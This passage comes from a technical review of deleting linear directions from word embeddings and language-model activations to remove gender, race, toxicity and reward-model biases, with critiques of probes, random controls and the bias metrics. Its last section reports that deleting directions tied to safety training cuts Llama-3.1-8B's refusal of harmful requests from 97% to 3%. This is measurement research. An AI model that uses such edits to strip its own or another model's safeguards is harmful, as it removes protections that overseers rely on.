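because u1 has length 1. Direct bias is then zero for every word in any embedding, whether or not u1 has anything to do with gender. The experiment with single components would also be settled in advance. The components are perpendicular, so deleting u2 or u3 leaves v · u1 exactly as it was, which matches the "negligible" effect that Kresin and colleagues report for the later components.

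If g comes from somewhere else, such as the difference between "he" and "she", the result depends on the cosine c between g and u1. Deleting u1 leaves a part of g with length √(1 − c²), which is 0.31 when c is 0.95. If the result fell almost to zero, it would therefore show that g and u1 nearly coincide. We would learn something about the pairs from this, but little about how much bias remains in the neutral words.

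Their assumption that the differences average to zero across pairs matters here too. They attribute it to Bolukbasi and colleagues, who instead centred each pair on its own midpoint. If the computation did subtract the mean across pairs, u1 may miss the shift that the pairs share. In the earlier three-pair example, u1 is (0,1), so deleting it reduces the direct bias of a neutral word at (2,1) from 1 to 0, but the word still has the value 2 along the axis that separates "he" from "she".

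With centring, the 48% describes only variation between pairs. Without centring, the energy along u1 is at least as large as the squared length of the mean difference, so the shift that all pairs share accounts for at most 48% of the average squared difference. The rest, more than half, would be specific to particular pairs.

### Why WEAT can rise

The non-monotone course of WEAT needs no special explanation. Let p be the average of the unit-length vectors in X minus the average of those in Y, and let q be the same difference for A and B. The WEAT score is then p · q, a sum with one term for each direction:

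WEAT = p1 q1 + p2 q2 + p3 q3 + ...

A term is negative when the difference between the target words and the difference between the attribute words have opposite signs along that direction. Suppose the first three components of p are (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), those of q are (0.5, −0.2, 0.3), and the rest are zero. The terms are 0.15, −0.06 and 0.12, which sum to 0.21. If the word vectors are not rescaled, deleting the first direction lowers the score to 0.06, and then deleting the second as well raises it to 0.12. The output gap in the previous section follows the same arithmetic. WEAT uses cosines, so it also rescales each shortened vector to unit length, which enlarges the remaining components.

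Deleting a strongly gendered direction may barely change WEAT. Male and female names may differ greatly along u1, which makes q1 large, but u1's term in the formula is still small if mathematics and art words have similar values along it.

A WEAT curve may be flat because the association is spread over many directions, or because it lies along a few directions that the pronoun pairs miss. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) deleted one direction from GloVe using three methods and computed WEAT's d. In its standard form, d is the WEAT score divided by the standard deviation of the associations across all the target words, so it lies between −2 and 2.

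| Target words | No deletion | PCA on gender pairs | INLP | R-LACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and art | 1.57 | 1.56 | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| Professions and family | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.15 | 0.78 |
| Science and art | 1.63 | 1.63 | 1.03 | 0.77 |

INLP and R-LACE, explained below, use a classifier to find the direction. Deleting one direction found by R-LACE halved the score d for an association, while deleting the first principal component barely changed it. But d stays the same if a deletion shrinks every association by the same factor, so the PCA deletion may have reduced the associations without changing d.

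### How far the vectors move

One of the two measures of damage that Kresin and colleagues use is mean vector displacement, the average distance between a word's old and new vectors. It rose steadily with k. This too follows from algebra, because the distance for one word is the square root of (v · u1)² + ... + (v · uk)², which cannot fall when k increases.

Deleting random directions would also produce a rising curve. A unit vector in 300 dimensions has an average squared component of 1/300 along a random direction, so deleting one random direction moves it by about 0.06 and ten by about 0.18. The useful number is any displacement beyond this, but the paper includes no random control.

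The other measure, neighbour stability, is the share of a word's nearest neighbours that stay the same after the deletion. It did not have to fall as k grew, but it fell overall, so it is better evidence that the later deletions do harm. One well-chosen deletion seems to do little damage. Ravfogel and colleagues compared GloVe's word similarities with human judgements and found a correlation of 0.399 before any deletion, 0.392 after R-LACE deleted one direction, and 0.395 after one round of INLP.

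### Finding directions with a classifier

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) starts with labelled vectors instead of contrast pairs. It trains a linear classifier on them, removes the direction of the classifier's weights, and repeats until a new classifier does no better than chance or the researcher stops. When each classifier has a single weight vector, each round removes one direction, so k is the number of rounds.

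Ravfogel and colleagues prove that INLP can remove more directions than necessary even in linear regression with centred data, where it is enough to remove the single direction along which the vectors covary with the label.

Their own method, R-LACE, searches for the subspace directly. It sets up a game between a classifier with weights θ and a projection P that deletes k directions:

min over θ, max over P, of the total loss of θ^T P x.

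R-LACE trains a classifier to predict the concept from the projected vectors, while adjusting the projection to make the classifier's loss as large as possible. It alternates between small improvements to each. Projections that delete exactly k directions do not form a convex set, since the average of two of them is generally not a projection. R-LACE therefore searches a larger convex set that contains all such averages. The researcher fixes k in advance and should choose the smallest value that reduces the classifier to chance performance.

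On GloVe vectors, a linear classifier initially distinguished male-biased from female-biased words perfectly. R-LACE reduced its accuracy to almost 50% by deleting a single direction, while INLP had not reduced it to chance after deleting 20. "Null It Out", the first paper on INLP, had reported that many mutually perpendicular classifiers could each predict gender, and took this to mean that the concept occupies many directions. The R-LACE result showed that deleting one direction could make all of those classifiers fail.

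Ravfogel and colleagues also deleted the first one to ten principal components of the differences between ten gendered word pairs, and gender prediction hardly changed however many they deleted. If their PCA subtracted the mean across pairs, the gender direction the pairs share could have survived every deletion. If it didn't, deleting all ten components probably erased the differences within those pairs but left gender predictable from other words.

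The results on BERT were similar. Ravfogel and colleagues embedded short biographies and reduced the vectors to 300 dimensions, and a classifier predicted the person's gender from them with 99.3% accuracy. Removing one direction found by R-LACE lowered this to 52.5%, slightly below the 53.5% obtained by always guessing the more common gender. Removing one direction found by INLP left it at 99.0%. INLP had to remove about 100 directions to reach 53.2%, which also lowered the accuracy of a profession classifier from 79.1% to 71.9%. The profession classifier's accuracy was 78.9% after R-LACE's single direction was removed.

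### The same methods on language models

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran both methods on activations that encode whether an answer is correct. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. For each question, they gave the model a correct and an incorrect answer and recorded the activation at the last token. They measured AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

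| Model | AUC before | After R-LACE | After 32 steps of INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| GPT-2-Large | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3B | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.75 |

The last column doesn't show that correctness occupies more than 32 directions, nor does the R-LACE column show that it occupies only one. Cho and colleagues point out that deleting one well-chosen direction is enough for any two-class concept, so R-LACE's success doesn't limit how many dimensions the model could be using.

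INLP probably progresses slowly partly because it has few training examples. Each dataset supplied at most 1,280, while Qwen2-7B's activations have 3,584 entries. With more entries than examples, a linear classifier can usually fit any labelling of the training data, so some rounds of INLP may delete directions that reflect only chance patterns in the sample. On GPT-2, the training AUC was 1.00 before INLP and still 0.94 after the first deletion, although the probe reached only 0.77 on questions it had not seen.

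In the same paper, Cho and colleagues estimated the number of dimensions in two other ways. They projected the activations of 11 models onto the directions that covary most with the labels, and probes worked best with two to eight of these directions. On the five models in the table, they also used distributed alignment search, which is trained to find a subspace where swapping the contents between a correct and an incorrect answer reverses a prediction. The best subspaces had one to five dimensions, and they interpret this as an upper limit on how many dimensions carry the causal effect.

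The evidence for that limit is weak. The swaps took place in stored activations and reversed a classifier's prediction, so they don't show how many dimensions the language model itself uses. The peaks are also shallow. For Llama-3B, the AUC lay between 0.935 and 0.944 at every size from 1 to 32.

The same activations can give a count of one, several, or more than 32 directions, depending on what the method measures. R-LACE searches for the fewest directions whose removal makes a linear probe fail, INLP counts how many probes can be trained in succession before they fail, and the sweep over directions measures how many help a probe when labels are scarce.

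### Deleting a probe's direction is not a test of necessity

Researchers often delete a probe's direction as the model runs and measure how much worse the model performs. They take a large drop to mean that the model needs the concept and a small one to mean that it does not. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained a new probe on the edited activations to check whether the deletion removes the concept.

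Jiang trained small networks with four layers and 128-entry activations on three tasks. In the parity task, the network must determine whether the number of ones so far in a string is odd. In the permutation task, it must give the combined result of a sequence of rearrangements of three objects, which has six possible values. In the bracket task, it must determine how deeply the current bracket is nested, from 0 to 10. Jiang used five architectures: a transformer, two versions of Mamba (which updates a running state instead of using attention), and two older recurrent networks, LSTM and GRU. Jiang ran each combination of task and architecture four times, for 60 runs in all.

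After the deletion, the new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of the 60 runs. On the bracket task, the transformer lost close to a third of its accuracy after the deletion, though a new probe could still read the depth perfectly. On parity and permutations, the losses in the main experiment were at most 4.9%. An appendix reports larger losses on parity in another experiment, 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer. The size of the loss doesn't show whether the model needed the concept, because a probe could still read the concept after the deletion.

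Jiang explains this with a two-coordinate example. Suppose the target y is +1 or −1, the activation is (y, y), and the probe happens to use the first coordinate. Setting that coordinate to zero leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still recover y without error. The model fails if its later layers use the first coordinate, but its output stays the same if they use the second.

The example also shows that one deletion can be enough. The two classes have means (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so their difference points along (1, 1), and deleting that direction leaves (0, 0) for both classes. Contrast pairs that differ in y would give the same direction as v1. Deleting a probe's weights fails in the example because the probe needed only one of two equally good copies.

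A probe's direction can also be a poor target for removal because of how the activations are scaled. Researchers usually rescale each entry of the activation to unit variance before fitting a probe. To convert the probe's weights back to the original scale, they divide each weight by its entry's standard deviation, which puts more weight on entries that hardly vary. In a pretrained Mamba model that Jiang fine-tuned on parity, activations varied no more along the converted direction than along a random one. Deleting that direction lowered performance by 0.02%, but deleting a larger subspace from the same model destroyed most of its performance.

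### Erasing a whole subspace with INLP

Jiang replaced the single deletion with INLP, stopping after 100 directions in the small networks if the probe had not yet reached chance. On parity and permutations, nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture lost an average of 78% to 98% of their above-chance accuracy. Deleting random subspaces of the same size removed at most 3.9%. The activations that had seemed unimportant in the single-direction test therefore mattered a great deal.

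Random deletion did much more damage on the bracket task. Every run reached the limit of 100 directions out of 128, and deleting 100 random directions caused losses of 31% to 64%. The difference between INLP and random deletion is clearer at 32 directions for some architectures. The transformer lost 83% with INLP and 4% with random deletion, while the LSTM lost 57% and 28%.

Jiang also fine-tuned two pretrained models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, whose activations have 768 entries. For these models, Jiang let INLP remove up to 256 directions. The table gives averages over four runs.

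| Task | Model | Directions deleted | New probe's accuracy | Loss with INLP | Loss with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Pythia-160M | 140 | 0.54 | 71% | 2.4% |
| Parity | Mamba-130M | 255 | 0.64 | 89% | 1.3% |
| Brackets | Pythia-160M | 256 | 0.42 | 92% | 42% |
| Brackets | Mamba-130M | 256 | 0.49 | 71% | 10% |

Only 4 of these 16 runs brought the probe down to chance, which is 0.50 for parity and 0.09 for brackets, so the numbers from 140 to 256 are not counts of the directions needed for full erasure. Jiang treats the losses as lower bounds on the loss from full erasure. Removing random directions causes a 42% loss because of how many are removed, since 256 directions are a third of the activation space. Without this control, one would attribute the whole 92% loss to losing the bracket depth.

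These counts also depend on the use of INLP. By the theorem in *LEACE*, removing one well-chosen direction would be enough for parity, and removing at most ten would be enough for the 11 bracket depths. Removing 140 or more may also delete other information the model uses. The random control only partly accounts for this, because a random subspace of the same size may hold less of the activations' variance than the one INLP found.

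### What a probe at chance establishes

If a linear probe trained after the projection performs at chance on texts it has not seen, probes of that kind can no longer extract the concept from those activations with that amount of training data. The failure of a probe trained before the projection is much weaker evidence, because removing its weight direction from the activations guarantees that it fails.

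Training a model against a classifier can also give the false impression that a concept has been removed. Ravfogel and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to predict professions while preventing an adversarial classifier from predicting gender from its vectors. By the end of training, the adversary's accuracy was close to chance, but new classifiers trained on the same vectors recovered gender with over 99% accuracy.

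A nonlinear probe can also recover a concept that a newly trained linear probe cannot. After R-LACE reduced linear prediction of gender from GloVe vectors to chance, a small neural network and a support vector machine with a nonlinear kernel both still predicted gender with over 90% accuracy. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore advised using linearly cleaned vectors only as input to linear classifiers. The layers that follow a deletion inside a language model are nonlinear, so this advice rules out most of the uses discussed here.

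In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) tried to erase concepts from nonlinear classifiers' reach using kernels. A kernel is a similarity function that lets a linear classifier work with nonlinear features of its input. After linear erasure, such a classifier could still identify gender in GloVe and BERT vectors with over 99% accuracy. They applied the R-LACE game to the kernel's features and trained a small network to map the result back to ordinary vectors. This blocked classifiers that used the same kernel, but classifiers with other kernels could still recover the concept. They considered exhaustive nonlinear erasure an open problem at the time.

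The choice of texts also limits what a probe test can show. Cho and colleagues trained probes for correctness on TruthfulQA and tested them on HaluEval, which has a different format. The probes scored between 0.18 and 0.47, below chance, while a probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. The TruthfulQA and HaluEval directions were almost perpendicular, with an absolute cosine of 0.08. Projecting out the TruthfulQA direction would therefore remove only 0.6% of the squared length of the HaluEval direction (0.08² = 0.0064). After that projection, a probe could be at chance on TruthfulQA while correctness remained easy to predict on HaluEval.

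The same deletion can affect a probe and the model differently, even within one dataset. In Jiang's LSTM runs on parity, INLP removed 97% of the model's above-chance accuracy, but a new probe still predicted parity with 86% accuracy. The deletion removed the form of the signal that the model's later computation relied on, while the new probe could be trained on what remained.

In one Mamba run on parity, a new probe scored 0.514, barely above chance, after INLP had deleted 23 directions, but the model still solved the task as well as before. Because the deletion was at the last layer, only the output stage could still have used the information. It may have survived in a nonlinear form that the final normalisation made usable, or along a direction with very little variance, which a probe trained with a penalty on large weights would tend to ignore. This single run shows that a model can keep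 an ability after a linear probe can no longer detect the information behind it.

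## What changes in model outputs: bias and toxicity experiments

The bias or toxicity score falls in most experiments that delete directions and then run the model through to its output. But a score can fall because the edit has broken the model, as happened with GPT-2 without the protection for common words. For example, a model that rejects every applicant treats all races equally. The experiments also find their directions in different ways, and only some do so by decomposing a difference matrix.

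### Pronouns and attention heads

Jahan's method, called ROBIN, deletes four singular directions from each of 20 attention heads. The test models were BERT and GPT-2, which have 144 heads each, and a smaller "distilled" version of each, with 72 heads. A head's output has 64 dimensions in all four models, so the edit leaves 60 dimensions of each selected head unchanged. The test sentences came from WinoBias, in which a pronoun refers to one of two people known only by their occupations. Swapping every gendered pronoun gave 1,584 sentence pairs, and up to 400 of them form a difference matrix for each head. Each row is the difference in the head's output between the two sentences in a pair, averaged over the tokens that changed.

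The bias score is

Gap = 100 × average of |p(version with "he") − p(version with "she")|,

where p is the probability the model gives to the pronouns. Jahan also zeroed whole heads for comparison and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Gap, unedited | Gap, heads zeroed | Gap, ROBIN | Perplexity, unedited | Perplexity, heads zeroed | Perplexity, ROBIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 45.97 | 20.73 | 19.14 | 12.11 | 13.43 | 11.98 |
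| DistilBERT | 10.78 | 2.15 | 2.51 | 13.56 | 25.16 | 14.48 |
| DistilGPT-2 | 14.65 | 4.49 | 6.95 | 126.23 | 311.88 | 135.29 |
| GPT-2 | 15.34 | 10.50 | 9.78 | 71.35 | 96.31 | 75.59 |

ROBIN more than halved the gap on three models and cut it by about a third on GPT-2, while raising perplexity by at most 7.2%. Zeroing whole heads shrank the gap more than ROBIN did on the distilled models, but it more than doubled DistilGPT-2's perplexity. The two methods rank the heads slightly differently, but their top-20 lists share at least 15 heads, so most of the difference in perplexity probably comes from what each method does to a head. Jahan did not delete four random directions from the same heads, so we don't know whether the singular directions matter or whether any mild edit to these heads would lower the gap.

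Because the gap subtracts one probability from the other, it can shrink while the model's relative preference stays the same. Suppose a model gives "he" a probability of 0.6 and "she" 0.2, a gap of 40 percentage points. An edit that cuts both to a quarter leaves 0.15 and 0.05, a gap of 10 points, although "he" is still three times as likely. Jahan does not report the average probability of the pronouns after the edit. ROBIN's method of ranking heads makes this more of a concern. It measures how strongly the loss on the pronoun responds to a head's attention weights and averages this over both versions of the sentence, without comparing them, so a head that helps predict pronouns of either gender can rank high. The gap also ignores occupations, so a model that prefers "he" in every sentence can score the same as one that follows stereotypes.

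Jahan used WinoBias pairs to rank the heads, estimate the directions and run the final test. The only check on other material was StereoSet, which measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to its counterpart. All four models started between 54 and 62, where 50 is neutral, and ROBIN moved each one 0.7 to 1.5 points further from 50. Jahan considers StereoSet unstable and gives no confidence intervals, so these results are weak evidence of harm. They also provide no evidence that the drop in the WinoBias gap carries over to other stereotypes.

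### Toxic text

ProFS, the method of Uppaal and colleagues, deletes singular directions from a model's weights to make its text less toxic. They justify the choice of directions with a model of how the activations for a matched pair of texts arise:

toxic text = a₁ μ + B f + C g + noise
non-toxic text = a₂ μ + C g + noise

Here μ is the direction of very common words, the columns of B are toxic directions, and the columns of C are topic directions. The vectors f and g give the strength of each toxic and topic direction in this pair. Subtraction cancels the topic term because both texts share it. Projecting out μ leaves the toxic term and noise, which the singular value decomposition then has to separate. The error in the recovered subspace is at most proportional to the size of the noise divided by the kth singular value of the toxic term, so ProFS may recover a toxic direction poorly if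 that direction varies little across the pairs.

In Uppaal and colleagues' data, the topic term does not cancel fully, which fits the vocabulary lists described earlier. The non-toxic texts come from Wikipedia-based sequences, and a text generator wrote the toxic counterparts. In one example, both texts open with "National netball associations have" and then report different news. Uppaal and colleagues note that some of the supposedly toxic texts aren't entirely toxic.

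The ProFS experiments tested the edited models on 1,199 prompts known to provoke toxic continuations and scored the continuations with an automatic classifier. They compared ProFS, which used 500 pairs, with DPO, which trained on 2,000.

| Model | Directions deleted | Toxicity, unedited | Toxicity, DPO | Toxicity, ProFS | Perplexity, unedited | Perplexity, ProFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 2 | 48.00 | 36.36 | 26.83 | 29.70 | 32.50 |
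| Mistral 7B | 10 | 42.45 | 36.42 | 30.40 | 7.49 | 7.99 |
| Mistral-SFT 7B | 10 | 33.45 | 23.96 | 26.03 | 8.22 | 8.83 |
| OPT 6.7B | 10 | 46.47 | 45.31 | 43.49 | 14.67 | 13.83 |
| GPT-J 6B | 10 | 45.31 | 43.67 | 37.36 | 13.24 | 14.53 |

ProFS reduced toxicity more than DPO did on four of the five models. On OPT the reduction was only 3 points, with a standard deviation of 1.4 across three runs. Perplexity rose by 7% to 10% on the other four models. The larger models' average accuracy on seven standard tasks changed by less than 0.7 points. The perplexity test is lenient because it uses text from WikiText-2, which also supplied the non-toxic half of the pairs. ProFS protects the direction of the average activation for that kind of text.

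ProFS needs little data. On GPT-2, it lowered toxicity from 48.00 to 30.64 with 50 pairs, while DPO with the same number reached only 47.38. With 500 pairs, the ProFS edit took 16 seconds, compared with about three minutes for DPO training. A method that adjusts word probabilities during generation lowered toxicity further, to 13.87, but its text was less fluent and each word took more computation.

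Uppaal and colleagues also edited the layers of GPT-2 one at a time. The resulting changes in word probabilities nearly added up to the change from editing all of these layers together. If the edited components had compensated for one another, editing them together should have had a larger effect than the sum. The earlier findings on self-repair therefore seem to matter less for toxic words in these MLP layers, though components that weren't edited may still have compensated.

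The main comparison is between deletion and training, so it doesn't show what deleting two or ten random directions would do. Perplexity rises only modestly, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain GPT-2's 21-point drop, but such damage could explain much of a 3-point drop like OPT's.

*Spectral Editing of Activations for Large Language Model Alignment* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduces SEA, a related method that also preserves directions associated with wanted behaviour. SEA starts from three activations for each question: one from the prompt alone, one from the prompt with a good answer, and one from the prompt with a bad answer. It decomposes two covariance matrices rather than differences. One matrix is between the prompt and good-answer activations, and the other is between the prompt and bad-answer activations. SEA then makes two copies of each MLP output, keeps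 only the leading directions of the good-answer matrix in one copy, and deletes the leading directions of the bad-answer matrix from the other. Finally, it adds the copies and rescales every coordinate to its original overall size.

On a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, SEA raised the share of TruthfulQA questions on which the best answer was the most probable from 36.96% to 39.41%. Used alone, deletion lowered it to 34.88% and keeping the good directions lowered it to 26.56%. This suggests that deletion can do harm, but the case is extreme because Qiu and colleagues deleted the directions that held 99.8% of the energy in the bad-answer matrix.

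Linear SEA hardly changed the model's social bias on BBQ, a set of questions in which the text states the answer but a stereotype may suggest another. Accuracy rose from 43.02% to 43.80%. When the right answer contradicted a stereotype, the model gave the stereotyped answer 51.9% of the time, down from 52.0%. A nonlinear version raised accuracy to 56.17% and reduced stereotyped answers to 42.6%, but it also lowered the model's score on a set of factual questions from 22.83 to 14.90.

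Qiu and colleagues suggest that a linear edit cannot separate biased from unbiased activations, but the nonlinear version's gain may have another source. The nonlinear version first applies exp(−z²/2α²) to each entry z. This gives the same value for z and −z, so every entry loses its sign before any directions are deleted. Applying the function and its approximate inverse without deleting anything would show how much of the gain comes from the deleted directions.

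### Decisions about applicants

Toxicity and pronoun scores are indirect measures of harm. Two studies instead asked models to accept or reject applicants, varying only the evidence of race or gender, but neither study used singular directions.

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, gave models invented profiles of university and job applicants, with names that suggested whether the applicant was Asian, Black, Latino or White. Using distributed alignment search, the training method described earlier, they found a "race subspace". Swapping its contents between two applicants changes the decision as if their names had been swapped. The subspace had 500 dimensions out of 2,048 in Gemma 2B and 1,000 out of 3,072 in LLaMA 3.2 3B. Swaps at the last token of Gemma's prompt produced the expected decision up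 to 85% of the time.

The bias score is the standard deviation of the four decisions (1 for yes, 0 for no) for the same qualifications, averaged over profiles and multiplied by 100. When race changes the decision for a profile, that profile contributes 43 if the races split three to one and 50 if they split two to two. Gemma's original score of 13.54 in admissions therefore means that the decision depended on the name for 27% to 31% of profiles.

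Nguyen and Tan compared two edits to the race subspace at a single layer. One replaced each applicant's component in the subspace with the average over applicants, and the other deleted the component. As a control, they deleted a random 500-dimensional subspace.

| Edit to Gemma | Bias score, admissions | Accepted, admissions | Bias score, hiring | Accepted, hiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.54 | 55% | 8.55 | 64% |
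| Average the race component | 5.75 | 60% | 5.31 | 67% |
| Delete the race subspace | 2.60 | 63% | 0.00 | 0% |
| Delete a random subspace | 0.00 | 0% | 0.00 | 0% |

The three scores of zero are failures, because the model rejected everyone. In hiring, averaging and deletion acted on the same subspace, but only deletion made the model reject everyone. The two edits differ only in the constant they leave behind, so the loss of the average component must have caused the rejections. In admissions, deletion worked better than averaging. Evidently, whether setting the component to zero is harmless depends on the task and the layer, even within one model.

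Averaging worked less well on LLaMA. In admissions, it lowered the score from 14.20 to 9.58 but reversed which group was favored. Asian applicants led White applicants 56% to 50.5% before averaging, and White applicants led 56% to 50% afterwards. In hiring, averaging raised the score from 26.79 to 37.84.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, edited far fewer dimensions, but at every layer and token of four models with 12 to 27 billion parameters. They used one direction for race and one for gender at each layer. They found each direction by subtracting one group's mean activation from the other's and dividing each entry by its standard deviation. They then set each activation's component along the direction to the midpoint between the two groups, an affine edit of the kind discussed earlier.

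The prompts used real résumés and told the model not to discriminate. All four models showed almost no bias in simple prompts, but adding details about the employer increased it. Text from Meta's careers page raised Mistral's preference for interviewing Black candidates from 2 to 11 percentage points. The bias consistently favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. After the edit, it was typically below 1 point and always below 2.5.

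Setting the component to zero also worked on Mistral and Gemma-2 in preliminary tests, but it left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Karvonen and Marks suggest that Gemma-3's unusually large activations are the cause, which fits the earlier point about massive activations. The midpoint edit also lowered Gemma-3's scores the most on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The 12-billion-parameter version lost 3.7 points and the 27-billion-parameter version lost 1.1, while Gemma-2 and Mistral lost less than half a point.

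### Moving the directions to new prompts

The two studies' results differ most on transfer. Nguyen and Tan estimated Gemma's race subspace from admissions profiles written as running text, then tested it on the same facts in a bulleted list. On the lists, averaging the race component cut acceptances from 41% to 4%, and deleting it cut them to zero. Transfer worked better in the other direction. Averaging the component using a subspace learned from lists lowered the bias score on running text from 10.94 to 6.44, with little change in acceptances.

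The paper counts the move from admissions to hiring as a success because averaging lowered the bias score from 7.28 to 2.67. But in the same test, deleting a random subspace lowered it to 3.95 and changed acceptances by only 6 points, so most of the improvement may be unrelated to race. The random control is also erratic, since it made the model reject everyone at the layers used in the main experiment but did little harm one layer away. Testing several random subspaces per layer would give a more reliable baseline.

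Karvonen and Marks had read about this failure and tested whether their directions transferred. They derived the directions from short synthetic prompts about decisions such as hiring and lending, and the directions still worked on full résumés with company descriptions. The directions also worked when the résumé had no name but mentioned an alumni group at a historically Black college or a mostly White university. A college also indicates prestige and region, but an edit built from explicit signs of race reduced the bias, which suggests that the models had inferred race from the college.

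Karvonen and Marks used larger models, two groups instead of four, and every layer instead of one, so the contrast does not show that mean differences transfer better than trained subspaces. The number of dimensions may matter more. A subspace with a quarter of the dimensions of Gemma's activation can hold much besides race, and a change of format could easily put information about the applicant's grades in it.

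The models may still represent race even though the edit succeeded in hiring. Dividing by the standard deviations turns the direction away from the mean difference, unless all the entries have the same standard deviation. Part of the mean difference then survives the edit, and the theorem in *LEACE* implies that a newly trained linear probe could use it. Karvonen and Marks say they aim to keep demographic information out of decisions, not to erase it from the model.

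### Reward models

A reward model scores answers so that developers can train a chatbot to produce better ones, and the chatbot can learn any bias in the scores. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (*One Bias After Another*, 2026) tested five reward models and deleted the direction of a bias from the last token's activation at the final layer. They too used mean differences instead of singular directions. For length bias, they took the average activation for wordy correct answers and subtracted the average for concise correct answers to the same questions. To remove several biases at once, they made the directions perpendicular to each other before deleting them.

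This is the simplest place to delete a direction, because almost nothing follows it. If the score is a linear function w · h of the activation, deleting a unit vector p gives

w · (h − p p^T h) = (w − (w · p) p) · h.

Deleting p is then the same as changing the weights that compute the score, and no later layer can compensate. Since p lies along the mean difference between wordy and concise answers, deleting it necessarily makes the average difference in their scores exactly zero on the texts that define p. Testing whether the edit is useful therefore requires other texts or other measures.

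For the length test, Fein and colleagues measured how often each model ranked a correct answer to a school mathematics problem above an incorrect one. The correct answers had concise versions of about 171 words and wordy versions of about 477. An older model based on DeBERTa did far better when the correct answer was wordy. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes ranked a short incorrect answer above a long correct one, which suggests that their developers had overcorrected. Deleting the length direction narrowed the gap between wordy and concise answers in both cases without reducing accuracy on the concise ones.

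The second direction represented hedging. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. Deleting the direction reduced this drop. The models then preferred the direct version of an answer on questions where they had ranked the plain answers correctly, and the hedged version where they had ranked them wrongly. This is better than indifference, and it is compatible with the algebra, which fixes the average preference but lets it vary between questions.

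Projecting out a direction did not fix sycophancy, the tendency to favour answers that agree with the user, or the models' preference for the writing style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues call such biases "high-complexity" and suggest that they are entangled with signs of real quality, so that removing one direction redirects the bias instead of eliminating it. Agreeing with a user who is right, for example, is part of a good answer. But the label is based on whether the projection works, so a bias may also be labelled high-complexity because the contrast pairs capture it badly, and better pairs might change the label. Fein and colleagues also support the distinction with counts of directions from INLP, which have the limits described in the previous section. They report that deleting the directions of the simpler biases did not significantly lower accuracy on RewardBench2,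 a general test of reward models.

### Effects on other biases

An edit aimed at one bias can change another whenever the two share a direction. Suppose the later layers act as fixed weights w, the deleted gender direction is v, and δ is the mean difference between texts about two racial groups. The racial gap in the output changes from w · δ to

w · δ − (w · v)(v · δ).

If the gender direction v is perpendicular to δ, deleting it doesn't change the racial gap. If w · δ is 1.0, w · v is 0.5 and v · δ is −0.8, deleting it raises the racial gap from 1.0 to 1.4, because the gender direction had been offsetting part of that gap. One singular direction can offset another within a single concept in the same way.

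Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, looked for such effects in ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They targeted one of four categories at a time (gender, race, religion or profession) and measured all four with StereoSet. Two of their four techniques project out a direction, which is the first principal component of the differences between activations for paired phrases such as "He is" and "She is", or "Black person" and "White person". One removes it at the second-to-last layer and the other at each of the last five layers. Of the remaining two techniques, one edits some of the model's weights and the other adds an instruction to the prompt.

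Chand and colleagues conclude that the techniques sometimes reduced the targeted bias but often increased bias in other categories or made the model less coherent. This is good evidence that a study of one bias should measure others. It is weaker evidence for their explanation that the model's representations of different biases are entangled. None of the four techniques deletes a random direction, so some of the changes may be ones that any disturbance of the last layers would cause.

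The directions may also fail to capture the intended concepts, either because the principal component analysis centred the differences across pairs or because both projection techniques apply a direction from the final layer at earlier layers. Projecting out a direction that doesn't capture gender would leave the gender score unchanged but still change the scores for race and religion, which would look as if removing one bias had affected the others.

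StereoSet's validation data has 976 examples for race but only 78 for religion, so four changed answers move the religion score by five points. The combined score that Chand and colleagues use multiplies coherence by closeness to neutrality, so it can fall even when bias has not increased. For example, a model with a coherence of 90 that prefers the stereotype 60% of the time scores 72. If its coherence drops to 80 and the preference stays the same, its score falls to 64.

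Coherence here is the share of examples in which the model prefers either the stereotyped or the counter-stereotyped sentence to an irrelevant one. The paper puts the score for random guessing at 50, but its own formula gives 67, because two of the three sentences count as correct. A badly damaged model can therefore look more coherent than it is, so the separate scores for each category are more informative than the combined score.

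## Sweeps over the number of directions, with random controls and planted ranks

Most of the output experiments described so far delete one fixed number of directions. Such a test can show that deleting ten directions lowers toxicity, but two of the ten may have accounted for the whole reduction, or deleting the tenth may have reversed part of it. In a sweep, the researcher repeats the test at several values of k, the number of directions deleted. Each deleted set contains the previous one, so the change in the result from one value of k to the next is the effect of deleting the added directions once the earlier ones are gone. Deleting random directions at the same values of k shows how much of the effect comes from deleting that many directions of any kind.

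### Refusal rates in three models

*Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (Nakamura, 2026) reports sweeps on models trained to refuse harmful requests. The difference matrix holds the differences between the trained model's activations and those of its base model (the version before this training) on the same text, rather than differences between contrast pairs. Its singular directions therefore describe what the training changed, and the top ones need not separate harmful requests from harmless ones. After each deletion, Nakamura measured how many of 100 harmful requests the model refused. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

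| Directions deleted (k) | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
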